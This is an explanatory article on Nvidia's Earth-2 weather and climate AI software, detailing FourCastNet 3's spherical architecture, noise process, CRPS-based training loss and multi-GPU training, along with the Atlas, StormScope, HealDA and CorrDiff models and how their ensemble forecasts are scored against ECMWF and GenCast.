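# Nvidia's Earth-2 weather software: CorrDiff, FourCastNet 3, PhysicsNeMo and the recipes for running and adapting them

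## What did Nvidia release, and what does each part do?

Earth-2 is a family of artificial-intelligence models, software libraries and tools for weather and climate work, made by Nvidia, the American company best known for graphics processors (GPUs). The family dates back at least to August 2024, when Nvidia Research presented StormCast, a regional storm model for the United States. In January 2026 Nvidia announced three new models and presented them, together with two older ones and the software that trains and runs them, as an open stack. Organisations can download the models, run them on their own machines and retrain them on their own data. Most of the parts are used at successive stages of producing a weather forecast.

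### Why forecasting needed supercomputers

Weather services have long made their forecasts by numerical weather prediction (NWP). A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each, and solves the equations of the atmosphere to find the values a few minutes later. It repeats this until the end of the forecast. Halving the distance between grid points takes roughly eight times as much computation, because it quadruples the number of columns of air and the time step has to shrink by about half to keep the calculation stable.

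The atmosphere is chaotic, so forecasters also want to know how far a small error at the start could change the outcome. To find out, they run an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same period whose differences show the uncertainty. Each forecast in the set is called a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose ensemble is the usual standard of comparison, runs 50 members from slightly different starting points.

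A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere everywhere, including over oceans and at heights where there are few instruments. Forecasting centres produce this estimate through data assimilation. Every six hours, they merge millions of readings from satellites, aircraft, balloons, ground stations and radar with a short forecast from the previous round. Modern methods treat the merger as an optimisation problem and run the forecast model many times to solve it. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts ECMWF's data assimilation at about 5,000 node-hours a day (a node is one computer in the cluster), or some 40% of the computing in the centre's operational breakdown.

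AI models first replaced the forecast step. Researchers trained neural networks on a reanalysis, which is a consistent reconstruction of past weather. Most used ERA5, ECMWF's hourly record on a grid of about 25 km. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict its state some hours later, typically six. It solves no equations of motion when it runs, and it needs few steps because each one covers hours instead of minutes. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models are several orders of magnitude faster than traditional solvers and often need only a single GPU. But almost all of them still take their starting state from a physics-based data assimilation system, which runs on a supercomputer. For instance, Nvidia's quick-start code for FourCastNet 3 fetches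 its starting state from the Global Forecast System, the American government's physics-based system.

### From observations to a local forecast

Data assimilation produces the initial conditions, the atmospheric state from which the forecast starts, and their quality limits everything that comes after. Gupta and colleagues write the growth of error as

error after time *t* ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)*t*)

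Here λ is the rate at which errors grow in the real atmosphere, and δλ is the extra growth caused by faults in the model. In practice, forecast errors roughly double each day, so a five-day forecast that starts with twice the error is about as good as a six-day forecast from the more accurate start. The formula also separates two ways to improve a forecast, a better model or a more accurate starting state. AI researchers have worked mostly on the model.

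The next stage is the global forecast, for which Earth-2 has two main models, FourCastNet 3 and the newer Atlas. Both use a grid with a spacing of 0.25° of latitude and longitude, about 25 km, and advance in six-hour steps. Each model takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and a 15-day forecast takes 60. At each step, Atlas predicts 75 variables at 721 × 1,440 grid points, or 77,868,000 numbers. Small errors can build up from step to step, so a model that is accurate over one step may still drift or become unstable over 60. To make an ensemble, the user runs the model repeatedly with different random numbers, and each run produces a different plausible forecast.

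A 25 km grid is too coarse to show a narrow valley or a single thunderstorm. The last stage is therefore downscaling, which produces detailed local fields from coarse ones. In Earth-2, CorrDiff does this. It takes the coarse fields for one moment and returns detailed fields for the same moment, so it does not forecast later weather. Each version covers the region it was trained for, and the one for Taiwan has a resolution of 2 km. Nvidia says CorrDiff can also produce quantities that the coarse input lacks, such as precipitation.

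Many different patterns of local rain are compatible with the same coarse field, and a network trained to minimise its average error predicts a blurred mean of them. CorrDiff, StormScope and one version of Atlas avoid the blur with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in steps. The developers add noise of known strength to a real weather field and train the network to recover the original. The noise ranges from very faint to strong enough to hide the field completely. The network also receives a condition, such as the coarse forecast or the last hour of radar images. To generate a new field, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean field, removes some of the noise and repeats. The early steps settle the large-scale pattern, and the later ones fill in fine structure. Different starting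 noise gives a different sample, so repeated runs form an ensemble. Diffusion is slower because every sample takes many passes through the network. On one A100 GPU, Kossaifi and colleagues measured 88 seconds per six-hour step for the diffusion version of Atlas, against 3.3 seconds for a version that needs only one pass.

This whole chain is slow and poorly suited to nowcasting, which means forecasting the next hour or two. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* that individual rain cells can form or die within 15 minutes, while kilometre-scale physics models often need tens of minutes to develop realistic storms. Their model, StormScope, skips data assimilation and the global forecast. It learns from sequences of satellite and radar images how storms develop, then predicts the images that come next.

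### How to score an ensemble

Two scores recur throughout the literature on these models. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is an error measure for a whole ensemble, and lower is better:

CRPS = average distance between members and observation − ½ × average distance between members

The second average is over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Suppose two members predict 2 and 4 and the observation is 3. Each member is 1 away from the observation, so the first term is 1. The four pairs (2 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 2, 4 with 4) have distances of 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1, and half of that is 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Either forecast alone would have scored 1, because the second term is zero for a single forecast and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The ensemble does better because its members lie on both sides of the observation. More spread doesn't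 necessarily improve the score, since members at 1 and 5 would score 2 − 1 = 1.

Kossaifi and colleagues use a variant called the "fair" CRPS, which averages the distance between members without pairing any member with itself. In the example, the average distance is then 2, half of that is 1, and the score is 0. This correction removes the disadvantage of small ensembles. With 50 members it changes the second term by only about 2%, but for very small ensembles readers need to know which version a table contains.

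The spread-skill ratio measures whether an ensemble's stated uncertainty matches its actual error. It divides the spread of the members around their mean by the error of that mean. A value near 1 means that the two match. Below 1, the members are closer together than their accuracy justifies, and above 1, they are too spread out. The ratio is meaningful only over many forecasts. In the example above, the mean happens to equal the observation, so the error is zero and the ratio is undefined.

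The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of score. Gupta and colleagues show that small changes in the scoring set-up, such as using a slightly blurrier analysis as the truth, can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours of lead time. They equate a 24-hour gain with a decade of traditional model development, so a small change in scoring can affect the result as much as the improvement being tested.

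### The January 2026 announcement

Nvidia presented the Earth-2 open models on 26 January 2026 at the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting in Houston. It described them as the "first fully open, accelerated set of models and tools" for AI weather and advertised large time savings, up to 500-fold for CorrDiff. Each new model has a product name and an architecture name, and researchers mostly use the architecture name.

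| Part | Job | Input | Output | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | Global ensemble forecast | Global initial conditions | Global weather fields every 6 hours | 0.25° (about 25 km) |
| CorrDiff | Downscaling for one region | Coarse fields for one moment | Detailed fields for the same moment | Depends on the version; 2 km for Taiwan |
| PhysicsNeMo | Training and retraining models | Training data and a model design | A checkpoint | Depends on the data |
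| Earth2Studio | Running models, singly or in a chain | A checkpoint and weather data | Forecast files and scores | Same as the model |
| Recipes | Ready-made code for a complete task | The user's data and settings | For example, a retrained model or a very large ensemble | Depends on the task |
| Medium Range (Atlas) | Global forecast up to 15 days ahead | Two global states, 6 hours apart | 75 variables every 6 hours | 0.25° (about 25 km) |
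| Nowcasting (StormScope) | Storm forecast for the next few hours, United States | The past hour of satellite, radar and lightning data | The same kinds of data, every 10 minutes | 3 km |
| Global Data Assimilation (HealDA) | Estimate of the current global state | 24 hours of observations | 74 global fields for one moment | 1° (about 100 km) |

PhysicsNeMo produces checkpoints, which are files containing a trained model's weights. Earth2Studio loads these checkpoints for inference, which means running a trained model. It also fetches the weather data and can run models from other developers, including ECMWF, Google and Microsoft. The recipes are maintained code and configuration that users copy and change. The training recipes are in the PhysicsNeMo repository, and Earth2Studio has its own recipes for running large jobs, such as very large ensembles.

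**Medium Range (Atlas).** Atlas reduces the global fields from a 0.25° grid to a 1° grid, which has a sixteenth as many points. A network with 2.4 billion parameters predicts how the weather on the coarse grid will change over six hours, and a second network restores the 0.25° detail using the full-resolution current state. Kossaifi and colleagues tested 56-member ensembles from 28 dates in 2020. Their best version beat ECMWF's ensemble on most variables. It also beat GenCast, Google DeepMind's openly available ensemble model, for about the first seven days, after which the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement in CRPS over ECMWF was largest at the start of the forecast, close to 50% for surface wind. Some of that is probably an artefact, because Atlas started from ERA5, the same record its forecasts were scored against.

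**Nowcasting (StormScope).** StormScope uses separate diffusion networks for satellite images and for radar and lightning, and predicts ten minutes at a time from the six latest frames. Pathak and colleagues compared it with the Warn-on-Forecast System, a physics-based storm model that supports American severe-weather forecasters, on 929 forecasts from 2025. StormScope correctly predicted 75% of radar echoes typical of moderate to heavy rain 30 minutes ahead and 50% two hours ahead, compared with 47% and 34% for the Warn-on-Forecast System, and it raised fewer false alarms. Most of this advantage was gone by three hours, although Nvidia advertises forecasts of up to six hours. These figures come from a rewritten paper that includes forecasters' ratings from spring 2026. They may not exactly describe the January checkpoint, because Nvidia mentioned satellite and radar data in its announcement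 but not lightning.

**Global Data Assimilation (HealDA).** HealDA converts about ten million measurements directly into a global atmospheric state, without using a previous forecast, in under a second on one H100 GPU. Gupta and colleagues trained it to reproduce ERA5. In tests on 2022, its error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, was about twice the difference between ECMWF's own analysis and ERA5. FourCastNet 3 lost up to 12 to 18 hours of useful lead time when it started from HealDA instead of ERA5, and it trailed ECMWF's ensemble by less than 24 hours. Gupta and colleagues attribute the weaker results to overfitting at large scales. They think this probably happens because the network has to infer the state of the whole atmosphere at once, and 20 years of data contain only 7,300 days, few enough independent examples for a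 large network to memorise. Nvidia recommends pairing HealDA with Atlas as the most skilful open forecast made entirely by AI, but in the paper's CRPS figures for day five, HealDA with FourCastNet 3 does slightly better on all three variables listed.

### What is available now

Nvidia (2026) put Atlas and StormScope on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on the day of the announcement and promised HealDA for later. It released HealDA on 16 March 2026, according to the model's page in Nvidia's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026). All three also run through Earth2Studio, which added FourCastNet 3 in version 0.9.0 in 2025 and Atlas and StormScope in version 0.12.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Earth2Studio*.

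HealDA is the least settled of the three. Nvidia warns on the reference page for this part of the software, *earth2studio.models.da*, that the programming interface may change without notice. Nvidia's worked example, *HealDA Global Data Assimilation*, uses archived observations from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. A forecast of tomorrow's weather needs a live feed from comparable instruments. It also requires a short wait, because HealDA uses observations from up to three hours after the moment it reconstructs.

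The supporting software changes quickly. Earth2Studio reached version 0.14.0 on 28 April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, and that was still the newest version in late May. New versions had been appearing every one to three months, so later ones have probably followed. PhysicsNeMo, which Nvidia called Modulus until early 2025, had reached version 2.2.0 by the start of September 2026, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. Nvidia's *PhysicsNeMo* catalogue page also offers a ready-made software container, release 26.06, dated 26 June.

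Nvidia said in January that organizations already using Earth-2 models in operation included the forecasting company Brightband, which was running Atlas for daily global forecasts; Israel's national weather service, which was using CorrDiff; and the Chinese solar company GCL. It said the US National Weather Service, The Weather Company and the energy company TotalEnergies were still evaluating the new models, and the Italian energy company Eni was testing FourCastNet and CorrDiff for forecasts of weather and gas demand.

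## How does FourCastNet 3 make a global forecast?

FourCastNet 3 is the third version of FourCastNet, short for Fourier Forecasting Neural Network. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version, a 0.25° global model that treated the weather map as flat. *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2023) replaced the mathematics for a flat map with a version for the sphere, which became FourCastNet 2. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) added local filters and a source of randomness so that one network could produce an ensemble.

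### One six-hour step

Every step of the forecast applies the same function:

u(n+1) = F(u(n), t(n), z(n))

Here u(n) is the state of the atmosphere at step n, t(n) is the date and time, z(n) is random noise and F is the trained network. The result, u(n+1), is the state six hours later. FourCastNet 3 needs only one past state to make a step, while Atlas needs two.

The state consists of 72 variables. Of these, 65 are five quantities given at each of 13 pressure levels: temperature, specific humidity, eastward wind, northward wind and geopotential, which expresses how high the pressure level lies. The other seven are the two wind components at both 10 m and 100 m above the ground, the temperature at 2 m, the sea-level pressure and the total water vapour in the column of air. On a grid of 721 × 1,440 points, each state contains about 75 million numbers. The state does not include precipitation,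 though the developers plan to add it.

The network also receives 12 fields that it does not predict, of which eight are noise and four are auxiliary. The auxiliary fields are a land mask, a sea mask, terrain height, and the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical. The sun's angle depends on the time of day and the season, so the program calculates it for each step. The other three auxiliary fields never change.

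### Where the randomness comes from

Each ensemble member gets its own noise fields, which the program updates at every step by the rule

z(n) = φ · z(n−1) + Σ σ_ℓ · η · Y_ℓm

The sum is over the spherical harmonics Y_ℓm, a standard set of wave patterns on a sphere. The degree ℓ sets how fine a pattern is, with a wavelength of roughly 40,000 km divided by ℓ. The order m, which ranges from −ℓ to ℓ, distinguishes patterns of the same degree by how their waves run around the globe. For each update, the program draws new random numbers η from a standard normal distribution.

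The factor φ = e^(−λ) sets how much of the noise carries over from one step to the next. With λ = 1, the value that Bonev and colleagues list, about 37% of the old pattern remains after one step and about 2% after a day. They describe the eight fields as differing in time scale as well as length scale, but list the same λ for all eight.

The factor σ_ℓ sets the strength of each pattern:

σ_ℓ = F₀ · e^(−k_T · ℓ(ℓ+1)/2)

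Increasing k_T suppresses more of the fine patterns, until only smooth, continent-sized blobs remain. F₀ rescales the result to keep the total variance the same at every length scale. Each of the eight fields uses a different k_T, from 0.0000308 to 0.505, with each value about four times the one before. The correlation between two points falls off with distance roughly as a bell curve whose width is √(2k_T) Earth radii. The widths are therefore about 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 km, so the network has random input at every scale from two grid cells upwards.

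Bonev and colleagues call this rule a spherical diffusion process. FourCastNet 3 takes the noise as one more input and produces the next state in a single pass through the network, so despite the name it is not a diffusion model like CorrDiff. The arrangement is a hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present state and on a hidden variable, the noise, that evolves by its own rule.

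The noise alone makes the members diverge, so they can all start from the same state. Nvidia's sample code in *FourCastNet 3 Enables Fast and Accurate Large Ensemble Weather Forecasting* starts them all from the same unperturbed state. Such an ensemble leaves out uncertainty about the starting state. Bonev and colleagues suggest this is one reason their ensemble spreads out less than ECMWF's in the first days.

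### Why a flat grid distorts a sphere

Every row of a latitude-longitude grid has the same number of points, so the points are closer together near the poles. Neighbouring points in a row are 28 km apart at the equator, 14 km at 60° north and about 120 m in the last row before the pole. All 1,440 points in the top row are at the North Pole.

Image-processing networks rely on convolution, which slides one small filter over the whole picture and takes a weighted sum at each position. On this grid, a filter three cells wide would cover more than 80 km at the equator but only a few hundred metres near the pole, so the same weights would be applied to quite different physics.

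The ordinary two-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits a field into waves, has a related problem. It assumes that the field repeats in both directions, which is true only from east to west. In the north-south direction, this assumption joins the North Pole to the South Pole, but air that crosses the North Pole continues south down the other side of the same hemisphere.

Both methods depend on shifting things across the map, but a sphere has no consistent shift. Moving one cell east covers 28 km at the equator and no distance at the poles. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) explains that the natural movements on a sphere are rotations, which preserve all distances and angles. A network built on rotations applies the same rule everywhere, so rotating the input rotates the output with it. The real Earth is less symmetrical because it has coasts, mountains and a day side, and the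 network receives that information through the auxiliary fields.

The spherical approach helps mainly in long runs. When Bonev and colleagues compared flat and spherical networks in 2023, the two were about equally accurate at five days. The flat network was stable for about 100 steps, or 25 days, while the spherical one ran for 1,460 steps, a full year. They also tested both on the shallow water equations, a simplified model of a thin layer of fluid on a rotating planet. After ten steps, the spherical network's relative error was 0.7%, against 1.0% for its flat counterpart. A second spherical version did worse than its flat counterpart, with an error of 1.6% against 1.0%. That version processed the waves with a non-linear network that did not preserve rotational symmetry, so using a spherical transform does not by itself guarantee a better forecast.

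### Global and local convolutions

FourCastNet 3 uses two kinds of convolution that work on a sphere. The global kind came with the 2023 model. The program first computes how much of each spherical harmonic the field contains, using a Fourier transform along each circle of latitude and a second transform, the Legendre transform, from pole to pole. It then multiplies each coefficient by a learned weight and converts the result back into a map:

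new coefficient (ℓ, m) = weight (ℓ) × old coefficient (ℓ, m)

The weight depends on ℓ but not on m, so the filter is circular and treats equally fine patterns the same way regardless of their orientation. The network also needs only one weight per degree instead of one per pattern. With many channels of data, each weight becomes a matrix that also mixes the channels. Every harmonic covers the whole globe, so one global convolution can link distant regions. ECMWF's physics-based model also does part of its calculation with spherical harmonics.

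Weather often does have a preferred direction, however. Winds blow more readily east-west than north-south, and air flows around mountain ranges. Many effects also travel only a limited distance in six hours. For these, FourCastNet 3 uses discrete-continuous convolutions, which are local:

output at x ≈ Σ_j k(R_x⁻¹ x_j) · u(x_j) · ω_j

The filter k is a continuous function on a small disk centred on the North Pole. R_x is the rotation that carries the pole to the point x, so the formula places an undistorted copy of the filter at x and evaluates it at each nearby grid point x_j. It multiplies that value by the weather there, u(x_j), and by ω_j, the area of the sphere that the grid point represents. Points near the poles each represent very little area, so their close spacing gives them no extra influence. The name refers to applying a continuous filter to discrete data.

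Each filter is a weighted sum of fixed wavelets, small ripples that fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the disk. Training sets only the weights. Because the wavelets can be directional, the filter can be too. The filters also need little computation, because each output point depends only on its neighbours and the work grows in proportion to the number of grid points.

### From encoder to decoder

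The network consists of an encoder that moves the data to a coarser internal grid, a chain of ten blocks that does most of the computation, and a decoder that returns the result to the original grid.

The encoder uses a local convolution to reduce the grid from 721 × 1,440 points to 360 × 720. The internal grid's circles of latitude are placed so that the integrals for spherical harmonics can be computed exactly. The encoder turns each variable into several channels without mixing variables, because fields such as humidity and geopotential look very different and would be harder to reconstruct if mixed early. Each of the five variables on a pressure level becomes nine channels, with the same filters at all 13 levels. With 56 channels for the surface variables, this gives 641 weather channels. Another 36 channels carry the auxiliary and noise fields, and every block receives these again.

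Within a block, the data pass through a spherical convolution, which combines information from different places, and then through a small two-layer network, which combines the channels at each grid point separately. The block scales the outcome by learned factors and adds it to its input. Eight of the ten blocks use local convolutions and two use global ones, a ratio of four to one that worked best in the developers' experiments. (One caption in the paper mentions only eight blocks, but the list of settings adds up to ten, and so does the name of the configuration file in the training code.)

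The decoder interpolates the data to the full grid and then applies a local convolution to each variable. The usual alternative, a convolution that also enlarges the grid, tends to leave a checkerboard pattern. The whole network has 710,867,670 parameters.

### Choices that keep long forecasts stable

Three of the design decisions are meant to stop errors from building up from step to step or to keep the output physically possible.

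FourCastNet 3 predicts the complete state of the weather six hours ahead. Most AI weather models instead predict the change over those six hours and add it to the current state, and the 2023 model had a similar shortcut from its encoder to its decoder. Adding a predicted change makes early training easier, because the weather six hours from now resembles the weather now. But Bonev and colleagues found it less stable over long runs, because noise in the current state passes straight into the next one, where the following step can amplify it. They also argue that it restricts the network to Euler's method, the crudest way of stepping an equation forward in time. A filter on the shortcut could remove the noise, but the choice of which scales to cut would be arbitrary. When FourCastNet 3 predicts the complete state, its blocks can clean up small-scale noise along the way.

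FourCastNet 3 omits layer normalisation, which many networks use to make training more reliable. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal values after each layer to a standard mean and spread. This discards their absolute size, which matters in physics. For example, a wind of 40 m/s behaves differently from a wind of 10 m/s with the same pattern. Without normalisation, a poor set of starting weights can spoil the training, so the developers chose random starting weights that keep the values at about the same magnitude from layer to layer.

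**A smooth clamp for water.** Humidity and water vapour cannot be negative. The simplest remedy would be to replace negative values with zero, but the sharp corner at zero introduces fine-scale noise. FourCastNet 3 instead passes its 14 water variables through a function that bends gradually:

- 0 if u ≤ 0
- u² if 0 < u ≤ ½
- u − ¼ if u > ½

At u = ½ the second and third pieces both have value ¼ and slope 1, so they join without a corner.

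The clamp prevents only one kind of physically impossible weather. In its model card, Nvidia warns that no mechanism enforces physical consistency in the predictions, and that the model may do poorly on weather unlike that of 1980–2016. Bonev and colleagues report no results for versions without these three features, so readers cannot tell how much each one contributes.

### The training loss

During training the network produces a small ensemble, and the loss measures how well that ensemble matches what happened according to ERA5. For each variable and each forecast step, the program computes

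loss = weight × (L_spatial + λ_spectral · L_spectral)

and adds up the results. The weight is larger for levels near the ground than for those high up, and the 2 m temperature counts ten times as much as each of the other surface variables. A further factor divides by the typical size of hourly changes, so that variables that change little from hour to hour still count.

The first term is the CRPS at each point x, averaged over the sphere:

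L_spatial = (1/4π) ∫ CRPS[{u_e(x)}, u*(x)] dx

Here u_e is the forecast of member e, u* is the ERA5 value, and the curly brackets stand for the whole ensemble. The CRPS for a single number is lowest on average when the members come from the true distribution. But an average of many such scores does not have a unique minimum, and a seriously flawed ensemble can score as well as a perfect one.

Suppose that two neighbouring towns always have the same temperature, and that 0 °C and 10 °C are equally likely. A perfect two-member ensemble has one member with 0 °C in both towns and one with 10 °C in both. Now swap the two members' values in the second town only. If the temperature turns out to be 0 °C, the scores are:

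| | Member 1 | Member 2 | CRPS in each town | CRPS of the sum | CRPS of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shuffled | 0 and 10 | 10 and 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |

The ensemble still contains one 0 and one 10 in each town, so each town's score stays at 2.5. But both shuffled members now have a ten-degree jump between the neighbouring towns, which never happens in reality. On a global grid, shuffling the members separately at every point would turn each weather map into noise without changing L_spatial.

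The last two columns show how to detect the damage. The sum of the two temperatures describes the large-scale pattern and the difference describes the fine-scale one. When the CRPS is applied to those quantities, the total rises from 5 to 15. It does so too if the temperature turns out to be 10 °C. The spectral term does the same for the globe, using the coefficients of the spherical harmonics:

L_spectral = Σ_ℓ Σ_m CRPS[{û_e(ℓ, m)}, û*(ℓ, m)]

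The hat marks a coefficient, though the paper's equation leaves it off the observation, evidently a misprint. Each coefficient is a weighted sum over the whole globe, so it depends on which values occur together in one member. Random shuffling weakens the large-scale coefficients and adds noise to the fine-scale ones, and either change raises the loss. NeuralGCM, an earlier model that combines physics with machine learning, had a similar term but filtered out the finest scales because they are hard to predict. Bonev and colleagues keep all scales because, they argue, the CRPS already allows for unpredictability.

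Even with the added term, the loss scores each variable separately. If two members swapped their entire wind fields but kept their own pressure fields, neither term would change, even though wind and pressure would no longer fit together. The network is unlikely to produce such mismatches because it computes all 72 variables of a member from the same state and the same noise.

Shuffling shows that a pointwise score can rate an unrealistic forecast as highly as a realistic one, but not that training on such a score produces unrealistic forecasts. Work on a rival model, FGN, suggests that it need not. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) presents FGN as learning how places vary together from the distributions at single points. FGN's average CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's, but this cannot settle the question, since shuffling leaves the CRPS unchanged.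 Bonev and colleagues cite evidence on the other side from two other models. NeuralGCM's forecasts become blurred, and those of AIFS-CRPS, an ECMWF model trained on the CRPS, accumulate fine-scale noise. They credit the realistic detail in FourCastNet 3's forecasts to the loss and the architecture together, but they call this a hypothesis and report no version trained without the spectral term.

### Three stages of training

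The developers trained the network on ERA5 data up to 2016. They began with single steps and moved on to longer forecasts.

| | First stage | Second stage | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting times | Every hour, to 2016 | Every 6 hours, to 2016 | Every 6 hours, 2012–2016 |
| Steps per forecast | 1 (6 hours) | 4 (24 hours) | 8 (48 hours) |
| Form of CRPS | Ordinary | Fair | Fair |
| Ensemble members | 16 | 2 | 4 |
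| Forecasts per batch | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| GPUs per member | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| GPUs in total | 1,024 | 512 | 256 |
| Weight updates | 208,320 | 5,040 | 4,380 |

Most of the training took place in the first stage. The model always steps six hours ahead, but a step can begin at any hour, so hourly data gave the developers six times as many examples as six-hourly data would have. The number of updates corresponds to about ten passes through the 332,800 samples.

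In the second stage, the network continued from its own output for four steps before the program adjusted the weights. This teaches it to cope with its own small errors. Fine-tuning extended the forecasts to eight steps and used only the five most recent years, in case the climate or the data had drifted since 1980. In this last stage, the developers also paired the members, giving the second of each pair the same noise as the first with the sign reversed, and found that this improved the forecasts. The three stages together took about 100 hours of running time.

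Training used two versions of the CRPS because each has a weakness. The ordinary CRPS favours too little spread when the ensemble is small. The fair version corrects this but can be unstable. If one of two members matches the observation exactly and the other is wrong by 10, the average error is 5 and half the distance between the members is also 5. The score subtracts the second from the first, giving a perfect 0. It would still be 0 if the second member were wrong by 1,000, so the score wouldn't limit that member's error. This occasionally made early training unstable. The developers therefore began with the ordinary CRPS and 16 members, enough to reduce the bias to about 6% of the spread term, and switched to the fair version once the network made sensible forecasts.

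### Splitting the work across GPUs

Training one copy of the network takes more than the 80 GB of memory on a large GPU. The 711 million parameters, at four bytes each, take up less than 3 GB, but the intermediate results take up far more. Inside a single block, the two-layer network produces 1,282 channels at 259,200 grid points, or 332 million values for one member. The program needs intermediate results from every block and every forecast step to work out how to adjust the weights, so the number of GPUs per member rose from 4 to 16 as the training forecasts grew longer.

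The software splits the work in three ways at once. It gives different forecasts in the batch to different groups of GPUs, divides the ensemble members among the GPUs within each group, and cuts the globe into pieces so that several GPUs share one member. The first stage uses 16 forecasts × 16 members × 4 pieces = 1,024 GPUs.

Physics-based weather models have long divided the globe this way on supercomputers. Each GPU reads only its own piece of the data from disk and holds only the intermediate results for that piece. The GPUs can handle calculations that concern one grid point at a time without communicating, but they must exchange data for the spherical convolutions, which combine values from different pieces. To compute spherical harmonics, for example, the GPUs first exchange data so that each holds complete circles of latitude for some of the channels, and then carry out the Fourier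 transform. They exchange data again so that each holds complete lines from pole to pole for the Legendre transform, and finally restore the original division.

These exchanges happen many times in every step, so the developers placed the GPUs that share a member as close together in the machine as possible. GPUs running different members can be further apart, because the members run independently until the end of the step. The program then gathers all members' values for each grid point to compute the CRPS.

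### Makani, torch-harmonics and PhysicsNeMo

The training code for FourCastNet 3 is in Makani, a library separate from PhysicsNeMo. Nvidia develops Makani with NERSC, the US Department of Energy computing centre whose machine ran the second training stage. According to Nvidia's *Makani* page, all three generations of FourCastNet were trained with the library. It provides the network designs, the losses, the three ways of splitting the work, and tools that score forecasts as they run so that huge ensembles don't have to be stored on disk.

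Nvidia describes Makani as research code for training on 100 or more GPUs. The company frequently moves stable features from Makani to PhysicsNeMo and Earth2Studio, which it recommends for commercial and production use. To train the 2023 spherical model with Nvidia's *Unified Recipe for Training Global Weather Forecasting Models*, a PhysicsNeMo example, users first install Makani, which adds the model to PhysicsNeMo's list of available networks. PhysicsNeMo has its own system, ShardTensor, for dividing one large input among several GPUs. Anyone who wants to repeat the training of FourCastNet 3 as Bonev and colleagues describe it needs Makani, but Earth2Studio is enough to run the trained model.

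The torch-harmonics library supplies the spherical harmonic transforms, both kinds of convolution, and versions of each that run across several GPUs. Nvidia first wrote it for the 2023 model. It extends PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning framework, and works without Makani or PhysicsNeMo. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (Kurth, Rietmann and colleagues, 2026) lists uses outside weather, including models of the solar wind and of the forces within molecules.

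Users of FourCastNet 3 also need torch-harmonics, and how they install it affects the speed. According to Nvidia's *torch-harmonics* page, the standard package runs only on CPUs, and the GPU versions come from Nvidia's package server. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers to save memory, but in that format the Fourier transform accepts only grids whose dimensions are powers of two. Neither 720 nor 1,440 is a power of two, so Nvidia advises people who write their own training code to switch back to 32-bit numbers for the transform alone.

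## How good are FourCastNet 3's forecasts?

In its developers' test, FourCastNet 3 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, and roughly matched GenCast. Researchers outside Nvidia have since found the same ranking for tropical cyclones, with smaller margins. Google's newer WeatherNext 2 is probably more accurate than all three, though the evidence is indirect.

### The developers' test

Bonev and colleagues started a 50-member forecast every 12 hours through 2020, a year outside the training data, and scored it against ERA5. They followed the rules of WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for global weather models, and took the IFS-ENS and GenCast scores from it. FourCastNet 3 had a lower CRPS than IFS-ENS on the benchmark's 16 variables. It matched GenCast on 15 of them and was slightly ahead at short lead times. GenCast was better on temperature at 2 m.

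GenCast had some advantages in this comparison. Its training data ended later, and it moves in 12-hour steps, so it takes half as many steps as FourCastNet 3 in which errors can build up. It was also trained only on states at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, when ERA5 is usually most accurate.

The paper shows these scores only as curves. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) lists the 2020 CRPS of GenCast and IFS-ENS on a coarser 1.5° grid. FourCastNet 3's curves nearly coincide with GenCast's, so GenCast's lead over IFS-ENS is a fair guide to FourCastNet 3's lead.

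| Variable | Lead time | IFS-ENS | GenCast | GenCast's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 1 day | 22.4 | 20.2 | 10% |
| | 3 days | 58.3 | 54.3 | 7% |
| | 10 days | 262 | 254 | 3% |
| Eastward wind at 10 m (m/s) | 1 day | 0.406 | 0.332 | 18% |
| | 3 days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 13% |
| | 10 days | 1.61 | 1.55 | 4% |

Dividing geopotential by 9.8 converts it to metres of height. At ten days, the two models' errors are both about 27 m and differ by less than a metre.

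Bonev and colleagues also found that a single FourCastNet 3 member had a smaller error than a single IFS-ENS member, even though its fields were just as detailed. Many earlier AI models reduced this kind of error by blurring their forecasts.

### Does the spread match the error?

For the first 24 hours, FourCastNet 3's members are slightly too far apart. They are then too close together until about 200 hours (just over eight days), after which the spread-skill ratio gradually approaches 1. GenCast's members are too far apart for most of the forecast.

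Rank histograms show the same thing. The developers make them by sorting the 50 members at each grid point from lowest to highest and noting where the ERA5 value falls. In a well-calibrated ensemble, each of the 51 possible positions should come up equally often, about 2% of the time. If the ERA5 value lands at either end too often, the members are too close together. FourCastNet 3's histograms flatten as the forecast goes on, but those for temperature and geopotential are slightly lopsided. Maps of the average error show that this is because the model is a little too cold at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, and its 500 hPa geopotential is too low near the equator.

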